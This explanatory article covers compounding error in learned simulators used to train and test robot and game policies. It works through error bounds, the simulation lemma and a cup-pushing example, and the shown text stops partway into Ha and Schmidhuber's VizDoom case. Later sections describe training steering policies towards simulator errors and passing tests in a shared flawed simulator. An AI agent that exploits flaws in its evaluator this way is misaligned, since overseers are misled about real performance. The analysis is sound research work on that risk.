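# Compounding Model Error in Imagined Rollouts: How Learned Simulators Mislead Agents, and What to Check Before Those Agents Act

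## Learned simulators and imagined rollouts

A learned simulator is a model, fitted to data, that predicts what follows from an action. An agent, meaning a program that chooses actions, can try out behaviour in the simulator without moving a machine in the real environment. Researchers also call such a model a dynamics model or a world model, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. For controlling a machine, it is enough to define a world model narrowly, as a model that predicts the next state from a state and an action.

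Predicting one step ahead is rarely enough to be useful. To predict further, a learned simulator has to start each new prediction from its previous one, so small errors can build up. An agent that searches the simulator for high-scoring behaviour may also choose behaviour that scores well only because the simulator is wrong.

### A cup near the edge of a table

A robot arm has to push a cup across a table so that a person sitting there can reach it. The cup should end up near the edge but must not go over. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and reward, describes such a task with a few standard terms, which *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) sets out.

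The state is everything about the situation that bears on what happens next: where the cup stands, how fast it slides, where the arm's fingertip is. An action is a command to the arm, say a fingertip velocity, sent ten times a second. The transition function, written $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, gives the probability of each possible next state for the present state and action. The reward is a number that the engineer attaches to each step. For the cup it might rise as the cup nears the edge and drop by 100 if the cup falls. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, and the aim of training is a policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return:

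$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $H$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards more the later they come. The effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of future steps that matter. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100 steps, or ten seconds of pushing. At $\gamma = 0.9$ it is ten steps, and the penalty for a fall three seconds away shrinks to about 4% of its full value, so training could well favour a push that ends in a fall.

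### Fitting the simulator and running it forward

Nobody can write down the exact transition function of a real cup on a real table, but an engineer can approximate it by programming a physics simulator from equations and measured friction, or by fitting a model to recordings of what happens. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a physics simulator may come with explicit conditions of validity, whereas trust in a learned simulator rests on its data and on how well it generalises from them.

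Each recorded transition holds a state, the action taken there, the reward and the state that followed. For pushing, such recordings exist on a large scale: *Let's Push Things Forward* (2019), a survey of robot pushing, describes a dataset of more than a million samples that vary in surface material, object shape, contact position, and the direction, speed and acceleration of the push. Fitting is then ordinary supervised learning. An optimiser adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a model $f_\theta$, usually a neural network, until its predictions lie close to the recorded next states $s'_i$, for instance by minimising

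$$\sum_i \left\| f_\theta(s_i, a_i) - s'_i \right\|^2$$

Some models predict a distribution instead of a single outcome. The model in *A probabilistic data-driven model for planar pushing* (2017) predicts both the expected result of a push and how much the result is likely to vary. For either kind of model, the one-step error is the error of a single prediction made from a correct starting state.

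An imagined rollout chains such predictions together. The engineer enters the cup's measured state, the policy picks a push, and the simulator predicts where the cup will be a tenth of a second later. The policy picks its next push from that predicted state, the simulator predicts again from there, and so on:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f_\theta(\hat{s}_t, a_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s}_t)$$

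The hats mark predicted states. The rollout uses no measurements after the starting state. The rollout length is the number of steps predicted before the rollout stops. A branched rollout is a short rollout that starts from a state recorded in the real environment. According to *Physical AI* (2026), this compromise limits reliance on distant predictions.

### Three ways to use it

A simulator can be used when an agent acts, during its training, or after training. Wang and colleagues separate these uses because the simulator's errors reach the agent differently in each.

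In planning, the simulator stays in the control loop. Before each push, a program rolls out many candidate sequences of pushes, scores them and sends the first command of the best sequence to the arm. It then measures the cup and starts over, a method called model-predictive control. Restarting from the new measurement removes the drift that built up in the previous imagined rollouts, but only after the arm has moved.

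Training in imagination improves the policy using rollouts of predicted pushes and rewards. The policy may no longer use the simulator by the time it controls the arm, but the simulator's mistakes can persist in the policy's behavior. Some projects alternate between imagined practice and new recordings from the real arm. Offline training uses only a fixed set of data, so the policy is first tested in the real environment after training has finished.

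Evaluation estimates how well a finished policy would perform. The simulator plays out the policy's pushes, and a person or program counts the successes or ranks one policy against another. Wang and colleagues say the value of such a test depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system under test and whether the simulated conditions cover the situations the machine will meet. Independence is easy to lose. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, treats it as established that one learned model can be used both to train a policy and to evaluate the result. Sharing a model is convenient, but it is also a reason to distrust the test. If a simulator wrongly keeps an overhanging cup upright, a policy that learned to leave cups overhanging will pass any test in the same simulator.

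### What the simulator predicts

State-based simulators predict a list of physical quantities. One example is the Robotic World Model, by Li, Krause and Hutter, which *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) describes in detail. The model represents a four-legged robot, the ANYmal D, with 45 numbers: the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity as seen from the body, and the angle, speed and torque of each of twelve joints. The network reads the last 32 states and joint commands and predicts the change to the next state. The robot receives 50 commands a second, so the 100 steps that the system imagines for each policy update cover two seconds. Each number in the state has a physical meaning that an engineer can check. But the simulator has no camera or terrain input, so it cannot represent a cup or a table edge.

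Compact latent models compress images into short codes. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) recorded 10,000 runs of a car-racing game under random actions and trained one network to compress each frame into 32 numbers. They trained a second network to predict a probability distribution over the next code. To generate an imagined rollout, they sampled a code from that distribution and treated it as the real next observation. For another game, they trained the policy entirely inside such a model. Dreamer, a later family of systems, also learns behaviour from imagined sequences of codes. Predicting such short codes takes little computation, but people can't easily read them. A code may record the colour of a cup but not that the cup is two centimetres from the edge of the table.

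Action-conditioned video models predict images, given the robot's actions. A vision-based policy can take these generated frames as input in place of camera images, which makes the models attractive for testing such policies. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports that slow generation limits how many tests one can run, and that errors that compound over long rollouts can bias the scores. Convincing images are also weak evidence of correct physics, since a generated cup can have flawless reflections but slide as if the table had no friction.

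### Why people accept the risk

Real experience takes a long time to collect. For each policy update, the Robotic World Model runs 4,096 imagined robots for 100 steps. At 50 steps a second, that is about two and a quarter hours of robot motion for one update out of many. Singh trained whole policies inside such simulators on a dual-core laptop from 2017, and each took 1.8 to 2.7 hours. No real robot could practise at that rate, and one that fell while practising would also need repairs.

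Testing has similar limits. *RoboWorld* lists hardware availability, safety, human oversight and physical access as constraints on evaluating robots in the real world. Some tests are too dangerous to run first on a real robot. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video model to look for unsafe behaviour. In one imagined scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its gripper touched a human hand. The researchers then rebuilt such scenes with physical props and saw the predicted unsafe behaviours occur. A simulator that finds such behaviour in advance is useful even if it is wrong about much else. Declaring a policy safe requires a far more reliable simulator, because the unsafe behaviours it fails to predict then matter too.

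### Three problems that look alike

When an agent succeeds in every imagined rollout but the real cup lands on the floor, at least three different things may have happened. People tend to blame "model error" without looking further.

Compounding error builds up over a rollout because each prediction starts from an earlier, imperfect one. Suppose the arm repeats a sequence of slow pushes that the recordings cover well, and at each step the simulator moves the cup half a millimetre too little, which no one would notice in a single prediction. After 40 steps the imagined cup is two centimetres short of the real one, which may already be over the edge. Errors can also do worse than add up. Once the imagined cup is in the wrong place, the fingertip meets it at the wrong point, so the cup turns the wrong way and the next prediction starts from an even worse position. How fast the error grows depends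 on whether the dynamics amplify or damp small differences. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) warns that predicted and real trajectories can diverge quickly after a contact event even when the one-step error is small. This drift doesn't require a change of behaviour, since *Revisiting Model-based Value Expansion* (2022) notes that the modelled trajectory leaves the true one although both start from the same state and execute the same actions.

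Distribution shift is the difference between the states in the training data and the states a new policy reaches. If every recorded push took place in the middle of the table and the new policy pushes the cup along the edge, the very first prediction there may be badly wrong, before any errors have compounded. Levine and colleagues note that the actions shift as well as the states, so a fast shove can be unfamiliar even in a familiar spot. Such gaps in the data can arise unintentionally. In *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, Ma and Rodriguez (2018) studied a robot that pushed a block, dragged it back towards the centre and pushed it again, 2,000 times on each of four surfaces. On plywood, the combination of dragging and pushing caused the block to start disproportionately often at an orientation near 100 degrees. A simulator fitted to those pushes would have relatively little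 data on other orientations.

Optimising a policy in a learned simulator can lead the policy to exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose the reward rises as a cup nears the edge of a table, but no recording shows a cup falling. The simulator therefore extends the tabletop smoothly past its edge, and an imagined cup can hang half over the side and stay there. Training compares many ways of pushing the cup and keeps one that leaves it overhanging, because that scores best. If the simulator instead toppled every cup within five centimetres of the edge, training would avoid that area and leave the cup slightly out of reach. Optimisation therefore steers the policy away from pessimistic errors and towards optimistic ones. This can happen even in familiar situations, because when the predicted scores of many candidate pushes contain small random errors, the top-ranked push is more likely than most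 to be overrated.

The three problems contribute to one another. A long rollout can carry the imagined cup outside the region that the data cover, and an optimiser can find reward there. They still need separate names because fixing one may leave the others in place. Shorter rollouts limit the drift but do not correct a wrong first prediction at the edge. Recording some pushes at the edge corrects that prediction, though it barely reduces the drift in the middle of the table. A broken cup does not show which fix is needed. Wang and colleagues make the same point about collisions in general, and ask for records of the intermediate states and predictions before anyone assigns a cause.

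None of these failures requires an attacker. The cup falls in all three cases above even though everyone involved did the recording, fitting and training in good faith. People can also poison a simulator's data or tamper with its inputs, and Wang and colleagues treat such attacks separately.

### Two kinds of uncertainty, and what an ensemble can tell

A simulator would be much safer to use if it flagged its poor predictions, but this is difficult because a prediction can be uncertain for two different reasons. The environment may be random, so that the same push from the same state gives different results, or data may be missing, which causes what researchers call epistemic uncertainty. Collecting more recordings reduces only the epistemic uncertainty.

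In practice, the line between them depends on what the engineer includes in the state. Ma and Rodriguez studied a robot that pushed a block 150 millimetres at a constant speed, with every push identical relative to the block. The block's paths still spread widely, and on some surfaces they split into separate bundles. Ma and Rodriguez traced most of the spread to the block's starting orientation on the table, which mattered because friction differed by direction. A model that includes orientation in its state can predict most of the outcome, but if orientation is left out, the spread will look random however many pushes the model is trained on. For the cup, the missing variable might be a damp patch or how full the cup is.

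To detect gaps in the training data, engineers commonly train an ensemble of models to make the same prediction. Levine and colleagues observe that different random starting weights are usually enough to make the models differ. The models give similar answers where recordings are plentiful, because they fit the same data, but extrapolate differently where there are none. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats agreement as grounds for confidence and disagreement as a warning of extrapolation. RWM-U, the follow-up to the Robotic World Model, uses five predictors and subtracts their disagreement from the reward for imagined behaviour. According to *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), such a penalty should both rank the places where the simulator is more likely to be wrong and estimate how wrong it is.

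Disagreement between models is an imperfect sign of epistemic uncertainty, because the models share their data and usually their design, so they can make the same error. For example, five simulators trained on recordings in which no cup ever falls may all predict that an overhanging cup will stay where it is.

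## How one-step errors grow along a rollout

The slowly pushed cup ended up two centimetres out after 40 imagined steps because each new error added to the earlier ones. The dynamics can also change errors that are already there. A ball released from two slightly different points on the side of a bowl comes to rest in the same place both times. Two pencils balanced on their tips, leaning slightly to opposite sides, soon lie far apart. The gap between the cup's real position and its simulated position can shrink or grow in the same way at every step.

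### The recursion

Suppose first that nothing is random. The real environment moves from state $s$ to $f(s,a)$, the simulator predicts $f_\theta(s,a)$, and both start from the same state and receive the same actions. Let $e_t = \|\hat{s}_t - s_t\|$ be the distance between the imagined and the real state after $t$ steps, and let $\varepsilon$ be an upper bound on the one-step error. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of the dynamics is the largest factor by which a single step can multiply the distance between two states under the same action.

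The error after the next step consists of the existing error, stretched by at most $L$, and a new one-step error of at most $\varepsilon$:

$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \varepsilon$$

Since $e_0 = 0$, the error is at most $\varepsilon$ after one step, $\varepsilon(1 + L)$ after two and $\varepsilon(1 + L + L^2)$ after three. After $H$ steps the sum is

$$e_H \le \varepsilon \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} L^i = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

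or simply $\varepsilon H$ when $L = 1$. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved this bound in a more general form that also covers random environments. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it gives:

| Rollout length | $L = 0.9$ | $L = 1$ | $L = 1.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 steps | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 steps | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

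Over ten steps the three columns hardly differ. At $L = 0.9$ the bound never exceeds $\varepsilon/(1-L) = 0.1$, because by step 50 the dynamics have shrunk the first step's error to less than 1% of its original size. At $L = 1.1$ the dynamics may have multiplied the first step's error by 107 by step 50, so an initial error of 0.01 accounts for more than 1 of the total bound of 11.6. The cup's two-centimetre error corresponds to $L = 1$, and it could have been 22 centimetres at $L = 1.1$.

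A more accurate simulator helps less when $L$ exceeds 1. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the number of steps within a given error from 50 to 100 at $L = 1$, but adds only seven steps at $L = 1.1$. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* accordingly sets the goal of keeping errors bounded over the planning horizon, not just reducing one-step error. Some researchers avoid part of the feedback by predicting several steps at once, as in *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019).

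These figures are upper limits. Asadi and colleagues show that a very simple system reaches them. In that system, the real environment multiplies a number by $K$ at every step, and the simulator does the same but adds a constant, so its errors all point the same way. Errors that vary in direction partly cancel. At $L = 1$, fifty independent errors of typical size 0.01 with no preferred direction add up to about 0.07 instead of 0.5.

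### Whose stretching, and errors at which states?

The recursion comes from adding and subtracting an intermediate state, and there are two candidates for it. One is the simulator's prediction from the real state:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} = \big[f_\theta(\hat{s}_t, a_t) - f_\theta(s_t, a_t)\big] + \big[f_\theta(s_t, a_t) - f(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

The left bracket compares two predictions of the same simulator, so $L$ must be the simulator's own Lipschitz constant. The right bracket is the one-step error at the real state $s_t$. The other candidate is the state that the real environment would reach from the imagined state:

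$$\hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} = \big[f(\hat{s}_t, a_t) - f(s_t, a_t)\big] + \big[f_\theta(\hat{s}_t, a_t) - f(\hat{s}_t, a_t)\big]$$

Here $L$ belongs to the real dynamics, but $\varepsilon$ has become the error at the imagined state $\hat{s}_t$.

An engineer who tests one-step predictions on held-out recordings measures $\varepsilon$ at real states. She has to combine it with the simulator's $L$, which she can at least estimate because she has the network. She can't combine it with the real table's $L$, because a network can be accurate at every recorded state and still greatly amplify small differences around those states. To use the real $L$, she would need the simulator's error at imagined states, such as a cup tilted in a way no cup ever stood, where she usually has no true outcome for comparison. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) states the recursion with the real dynamics'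 constant, so it requires the limit $\varepsilon$ to hold at all states that the rollouts visit.

Asadi and colleagues avoid the choice by requiring $\varepsilon$ to hold for every state and action. Both derivations are then valid, so they can use whichever $L$ is smaller. However, no finite test set can show that a model meets this requirement.

They also tested whether limiting the simulator's $L$ helps. For Cart Pole, a standard task in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, they fitted networks to 15,000 transitions with different caps on the size of the weights, trained policies in the resulting simulators, and ran those policies in the actual task. They did the same for a pendulum with 10,000 transitions. In both tasks, an intermediate cap gave the best policies. A tight cap presumably keeps the network from fitting the dynamics, which raises $\varepsilon$, while a loose one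 permits a large $L$. The comparison shows the policies' scores but not the error along the rollouts. Capping weights also reduces ordinary overfitting, so slower compounding may not be the whole reason for the gain.

### Measured growth

Descriptions of compounding error often hold only when $L$ is above 1. *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey of Architectures, Methodologies, Reasoning Paradigms, and Applications* (2026) states that when a simulator takes its own predictions as input, small inaccuracies "accumulate multiplicatively over the rollout horizon". Under the formula above, that happens in one of the three cases, and measurements agree with the formula.

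Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, built linear systems whose stability they could set exactly. The state consists of three numbers and follows

$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + \omega_t$$

where $\omega_t$ is a little random noise. All three eigenvalues of the matrix $A$, which control engineers call poles, equal a chosen number $\rho$. Below 1, any disturbance eventually dies out. Above 1 it grows. For each $\rho$ they trained neural networks on 100 trajectories with random actions, then let the networks predict 100 new trajectories step by step.

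In the stable systems, the error soon settled at a steady value instead of multiplying. The degree of stability made little difference for poles up to about 0.25. Accuracy fell quickly as $\rho$ approached 1, and above 1 the predictions diverged too fast for Lambert and colleagues to plot.

A prediction can be useless even when its error has stopped growing. The state of a stable system stays within a limited range, and a prediction that stays there too cannot be wrong by much more than the width of that range. On these linear systems, predicting zero at every step did about as well as the networks. Lambert and colleagues report that the error mostly levels off when the predictions are already useless for control. This is partly because they drew a new $A$ and $B$ at random for every trajectory, and the network's inputs did not identify them. The actions therefore affected its predictions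 like noise, and when they set $B$ to zero, the squared error fell by a factor of about 100.

The experiment also exposes a weakness of the recursion, because a stable system can have an $L$ above 1. In one such system, two numbers both halve at every step, and the old second number is also added to the first. Any disturbance dies out, but if both numbers are off by 1, the first will be off by 1.5 a step later, so $L$ is 1.5 when error is measured as the larger of the two errors. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 50 steps, the recursion gives a bound of about 13 million, while the error can never exceed 0.06. Counting errors in the second number four times as heavily lowers $L$ to 0.75 and the bound to 0.16. A large $L$ may therefore reflect the engineer's choice of units, so an exponential bound is not evidence that the error grows exponentially.

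Lambert and colleagues also varied other properties of the linear systems. More noise made the predictions worse throughout but did not make them diverge faster. Raising the number of state variables from 3 to 81 had a similar effect, as long as the researchers limited the overall size of $A$. Network size and the amount of training data mattered little. The researchers conclude that the dynamics of the system usually matter more than the design of the model, although simple linear systems are where one would expect design to matter least.

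The results for robots were less consistent. In simulations of a cart with a pole, a reaching arm and a small quadrotor drone, the error curves differed in size and shape, and no type of model was the most accurate on all three. On real recordings from a 27-gram drone, networks trained on data sampled at a lower rate were clearly more accurate. Each of their steps covers more time, so the drone's movement is larger relative to the measurement noise, and predicting a given number of seconds ahead takes fewer steps.

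The recursion applies the same actions to the real and the imagined state, but in an imagined rollout the policy chooses its actions from the imagined state, so the actions drift apart as well. When Lambert and colleagues recomputed the actions from the imagined state instead of replaying the recorded ones, the squared error on the three robot tasks rose about tenfold, or roughly threefold in distance. A test that replays recorded actions can therefore make a simulator look better than it will be in training. Recomputing the actions can also reduce the error, because a policy that steers the cup towards a fixed target pulls the real and the imagined cup towards each other.

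Error can both grow and level off in the same system. In a chaotic system, two nearly identical states move apart exponentially. Lambert and colleagues tested a learned model on the classic example, the Lorenz equations, but its error stayed bounded because the real and predicted trajectories both keep circling within the same region.

*SmallWorlds* (2025) shows that error growth depends on the simulator as well as the dynamics. It compared several learned simulators on the same three tasks. One of them, MoSim, had relatively low short-term error, but its error then grew exponentially, while the errors of three others rose much less. Because the tasks were the same, the difference must come from the simulators, which fits the derivation, where $L$ is a property of the simulator. The paper suggests that the other three gradually lose information about the particular trajectory and fall back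 on a general understanding of the dynamics. If so, their flat error curves, like those of the linear systems, don't show that their predictions are useful. On a task with a spinning object, the error even fell, probably because the object came to rest and became easy to predict.

### Random environments and the error in the return

When the environment is random, a real and an imagined rollout can end in different states even if the simulator is perfect, so we have to compare distributions of states instead. Asadi and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. They obtain the same sum as before.

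Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, ask instead how much probability the two distributions share. Let $P(s' \mid s)$ be the real probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under a given policy and $\hat{P}(s' \mid s)$ the simulator's, and suppose that in every state

$$\sum_{s'} \big|P(s' \mid s) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s)\big| \le \varepsilon_T$$

Whatever probability the simulator wrongly adds to some next states it must take from others, so it misplaces at most $\varepsilon_T/2$ and the two distributions overlap by at least $1 - \varepsilon_T/2$. Of the probability that they still share after $t$ steps, at least the same fraction stays shared after the next step. Starting from a common state, the overlap after $t$ steps is therefore at least

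$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon_T}{2}\right)^t$$

With $\varepsilon_T = 0.02$, the two distributions lose at most 1% of their shared probability per step, so at least 60% remains after 50 steps and 37% after 100. Adding up the one-step errors instead would give a total difference of $t\,\varepsilon_T$. This sum reaches 2, the largest possible difference between two distributions, after 100 steps and then exceeds it.

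The simulation lemma bounds the error in the return that such a one-step error can cause. Kearns and Singh proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) to work out how often an agent must visit a state before it can rely on its estimates there. In an environment with $N$ states, let $T$ be the number of steps that matter and $G$ the largest return possible in those steps. To predict a policy's return to within $\eta$, it is enough to know each reward and transition probability to within the order of $(\eta/(NTG))^2$.

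Errors do multiply in their proof. Kearns and Singh set aside all paths that cross a very improbable transition. On the remaining paths, each step distorts the path's probability by a factor of at most $1 + \Delta$, so $T$ steps distort it by at most $(1+\Delta)^T$. This factor stays close to 1 if $\Delta$ is small compared with $1/T$, so the accuracy the simulator needs rises only polynomially with the horizon.

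Later work states the lemma with $\varepsilon_T$ and with $\varepsilon_R$, the largest error in the reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $V$ is the expected discounted return from a state, then

$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

A reward error is multiplied by the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, and a transition error by its square, because a cup predicted in the wrong place also leads to wrong rewards at later steps. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same pattern for a finite number of steps, where the effect is linear for errors in the reward model and may be quadratic for errors in the predicted states. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Ramadge, 2020) states that the bound behind MBPO, a method that trains on branched rollouts, is also quadratic.

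With $\gamma = 0.99$, exact rewards and $\varepsilon_T = 0.02$, the formula allows an error of 99. The highest possible value is 100, so the bound rules out almost nothing. Lobel and Parr trace this to double counting: the usual proof charges for another 1% of misplaced probability at every step, even when that probability went astray long before. Using the overlap instead, they obtain

$$|V - \hat{V}| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}$$

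which gives about 50 for the same numbers. For small errors the two formulas nearly agree. At $\varepsilon_T = 0.002$ they give 9.9 and 9.0, as the older bound is the linear approximation of the newer one.

No better bound is possible under these conditions, and Lobel and Parr prove it with two states. In terms of the cup, one state is "standing on the table", with a reward of 1 per step, and the other is "on the floor", with a reward of 0. In the real environment the cup stays where it is forever, so a standing cup is worth 100. The simulator differs only in letting a standing cup fall with probability $\varepsilon_T/2$, or 1%, at each step. Its value for the standing cup is

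$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.99 \times 0.99} \approx 50.3$$

and the error is 49.7, exactly what the bound allows. The formula is symmetric, so the roles can be reversed. A real cup that falls once in a hundred steps, in a simulator where cups never fall, looks worth 100 when it is worth 50. Nobody would notice this error in a single prediction, as the simulator is right 99 times out of 100.

The bound compares one policy's return in the simulator with its return in the real environment. A policy that is optimal in the simulator can fall short of the best policy in the real environment by up to twice the bound, since the simulator may underestimate the best policy's return and overestimate that of the policy the agent chooses. In the example, twice the bound is about 99.5, so even the tight version guarantees almost nothing about a policy trained in the simulator.

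### Good theory, poor reputation

Learned simulators have a reputation for compounding errors worse than model-free methods, which learn a policy or its values directly without predicting states. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, points out that theory gives little support for this. Jiang writes the simulation lemma as

$$|J - \hat{J}| \le \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\hat{P}(\cdot \mid s,a) - P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big\|_1\Big]$$

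where $J$ and $\hat{J}$ are the policy's real and imagined returns, $V_{\max}$ is the highest possible value and the average runs over the states and actions that the policy meets in the real environment. The error no longer has to be small everywhere. It also grows only linearly with the effective horizon, which Jiang calls the best one can hope for in general, whereas popular model-free methods often have a quadratic dependence when they search for a good policy. (The linear count treats $V_{\max}$ as fixed. If one fixes the reward per step instead, $V_{\max}$ itself grows with the horizon and the square returns.)

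Jiang's proposed explanation is that practitioners minimise a different one-step error from the one in the lemma. The lemma requires a small difference in probability, which calls for training a simulator to predict distributions and maximising the probability it gives to the recorded next states. Most engineers instead train a network to predict a single next state and minimise its squared distance from the recorded one. If such a network puts a cup one millimetre from where it really lands, the distance is tiny, but the predicted and real distributions do not overlap at all, so the lemma guarantees nothing. On this view, the problem is that the one-step error was never small in the required sense, not that errors accumulate. As evidence, Jiang cites Talvitie's 2017 experiments, in which simulators trained on raw pixels generated images that the real system could never produce, and errors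 often accumulated badly afterwards.

Jiang offers this only as one possible explanation, and the note contains no experiment that isolates it. It is compatible with the Lipschitz recursion. When error is measured by overlap, a miss of any size counts as a complete miss, so the error cannot grow, whereas when it is measured by distance, a small miss starts out small and the dynamics determine how large it becomes.

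Squared distance is a sound measure when nearby states have nearly the same value. If the values that the simulator assigns to two states never differ by more than $K$ times the distance between them, the error in the return is at most $\gamma K/(1-\gamma)$ times the average one-step distance error. Fan and Ramadge doubt that values are generally this smooth. A slight nudge to the leg of a robot that is close to falling can make it lose a long series of future rewards, so even where a finite $K$ exists, it can be very large. Similarly, when the cup is near the edge of the table, a millimetre may decide whether it falls.

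Jiang's condition concerns values in the simulator, which an engineer can check, unlike values in the real environment. But the simulator that extends the tabletop past its edge would easily pass this check, because its values are smooth when no imagined cup ever falls. The lemma still holds, but this simulator's large one-step errors are at the edge, where the engineer has no recordings.

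## How training turns simulator errors into false success

The simulation lemma limits how wrong a simulator can be about any one policy, but it doesn't cover which policy training will select. Training favors policies with high imagined returns, whether those returns come from good behavior or from simulator errors. An engineer can therefore measure the simulator's typical error correctly and still badly overestimate how well the trained policy will perform.

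### The best of a thousand policies

Take 1,000 ways of pushing the cup that all have the same real return $J$. The simulator's estimate for policy $i$ is off by a random amount:

$$\hat J_i = J + \xi_i$$

The errors $\xi_i$ are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation 10. On average the simulator is right, and anyone who checks it on a few randomly picked policies will find errors of roughly ten points in both directions. But a normal error exceeds three standard deviations about once in 740 draws, so among 1,000 policies there is usually at least one that looks more than 30 points too good. Training keeps the policy with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate exceeds the real return by

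$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \hat J_i\Big] - J = 10 \cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i z_i\Big] \approx 10 \times 3.24 \approx 32$$

where the $z_i$ are 1,000 standard normal numbers. The whole 32 points are error, since no policy is really better than another.

Searching more policies makes this worse, though slowly. The best of ten policies looks about 15 points too good, the best of 100 about 25, and the best of a million about 49. Halving the simulator's errors halves these overestimates.

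Policies usually differ in quality, so selection also finds real improvements. Suppose the real returns are also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 30. The winner will look about 102 points better than the average policy, and about 92 of those points are real. If the standard deviation of the real returns is only 10, the winner looks 46 points better, and half of that is error. The less the policies really differ, the more the choice depends on the simulator's errors. This is common late in training, when the bad policies are gone.

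The 32-point figure assumes independent normal errors, which is a simplification. The winner may be overrated by less, because an error that raises every imagined return equally gives no policy an advantage, and similar policies share much of their error. It may also be overrated by far more if a flaw, such as the tabletop that continues past its edge, gives a few policies a huge bonus and the others nothing. If one policy in 1,000 benefits from the flaw, a random sample of 1,000 policies has a 63% chance of including at least one that does, and a sample of 10,000 almost certainly includes one.

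Running the winner again in the same simulator averages out luck in the individual rollouts, but not $\xi_i$, which comes from the simulator itself.

### Following the error uphill

Picking from a list finds only those errors that some candidate happens to hit. Most training instead adjusts the policy's parameters step by step, in the direction that raises the imagined return fastest. If $E = \hat J - J$ is the amount by which the simulator overrates a policy, that direction is

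$$\nabla \hat J = \nabla J + \nabla E$$

Each training step therefore moves the policy towards a higher sum of real return $J$ and error $E$. Where the real return is flat, as it is among the 1,000 equal policies, the step only increases the overrating. At the best real policy, $\nabla J$ is also zero but $\nabla E$ usually isn't, so further training moves the agent away from that policy.

When a policy has many parameters, following the gradient finds errors far more efficiently than random search. With 1,000 parameters, a small step in a random direction typically changes $E$ by about 3% as much as a step of the same length along $\nabla E$. Even the best of 1,000 random steps raises $E$ by only about 10% as much. The gradient provides this advantage at every step.

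Training can obtain the gradient in two ways. Likelihood-ratio methods try slightly different random actions and make those that led to higher returns more probable, so they need only the simulator's outputs. Backpropagation through the simulator computes how steeply each predicted state changes with each action and chains these slopes together over the rollout. It therefore relies on the simulator's slopes as well as its predictions, and the slopes can be wrong even when the predictions are accurate. Suppose the cup really moves one millimetre for each extra millimetre of push. The simulator's error could stay within half a millimetre everywhere but ripple with a period of two millimetres of push. The slope of that ripple reaches about 1.6 in each direction, enough to outweigh the true slope of 1, so at some points the simulator predicts that pushing further moves the cup backwards.

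Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, object to backpropagating through a learned simulator because it isn't trained to give accurate slopes. With a single learned simulator, they found that likelihood-ratio methods trained more stably than backpropagation and produced much better policies. However, their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong slopes, because backpropagated gradients can also explode or vanish over a long rollout. Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, provide more direct evidence from a simulated pendulum. As they lengthened the rollout, gradients through a learned simulator became much more variable, while gradients through the exact dynamics stayed within a reasonable range.

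Changing the method does not remove the incentive. Likelihood-ratio methods estimate the slope of the same imagined return, so they climb its errors too.

### The monsters that never fired

Ha and Schmidhuber found a clear case of exploitation in the second game they built a simulator for. In *Take Cover*, a scenario in the VizDoom game environment, monsters on the far side of a room shoot fireballs and the agent has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the agent averages more than 750 steps over 100 attempts.

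Ha and Schmidhuber built the simulator much as they had for the car-racing game, but its recurrent network now predicted whether the agent would die as well as the next code. Because survival is the only reward, these two predictions were enough to replace the game with a simulation, which they call a dream. The policy was a linear function with 1,088 parameters. Its inputs were the current code and the network's hidden state, which is the memory the network carries from step to step. They trained the policy with an evolution strategy, which tries many variations of the parameters and shifts the search towards those that score well, so they needed no gradients through the simulator.

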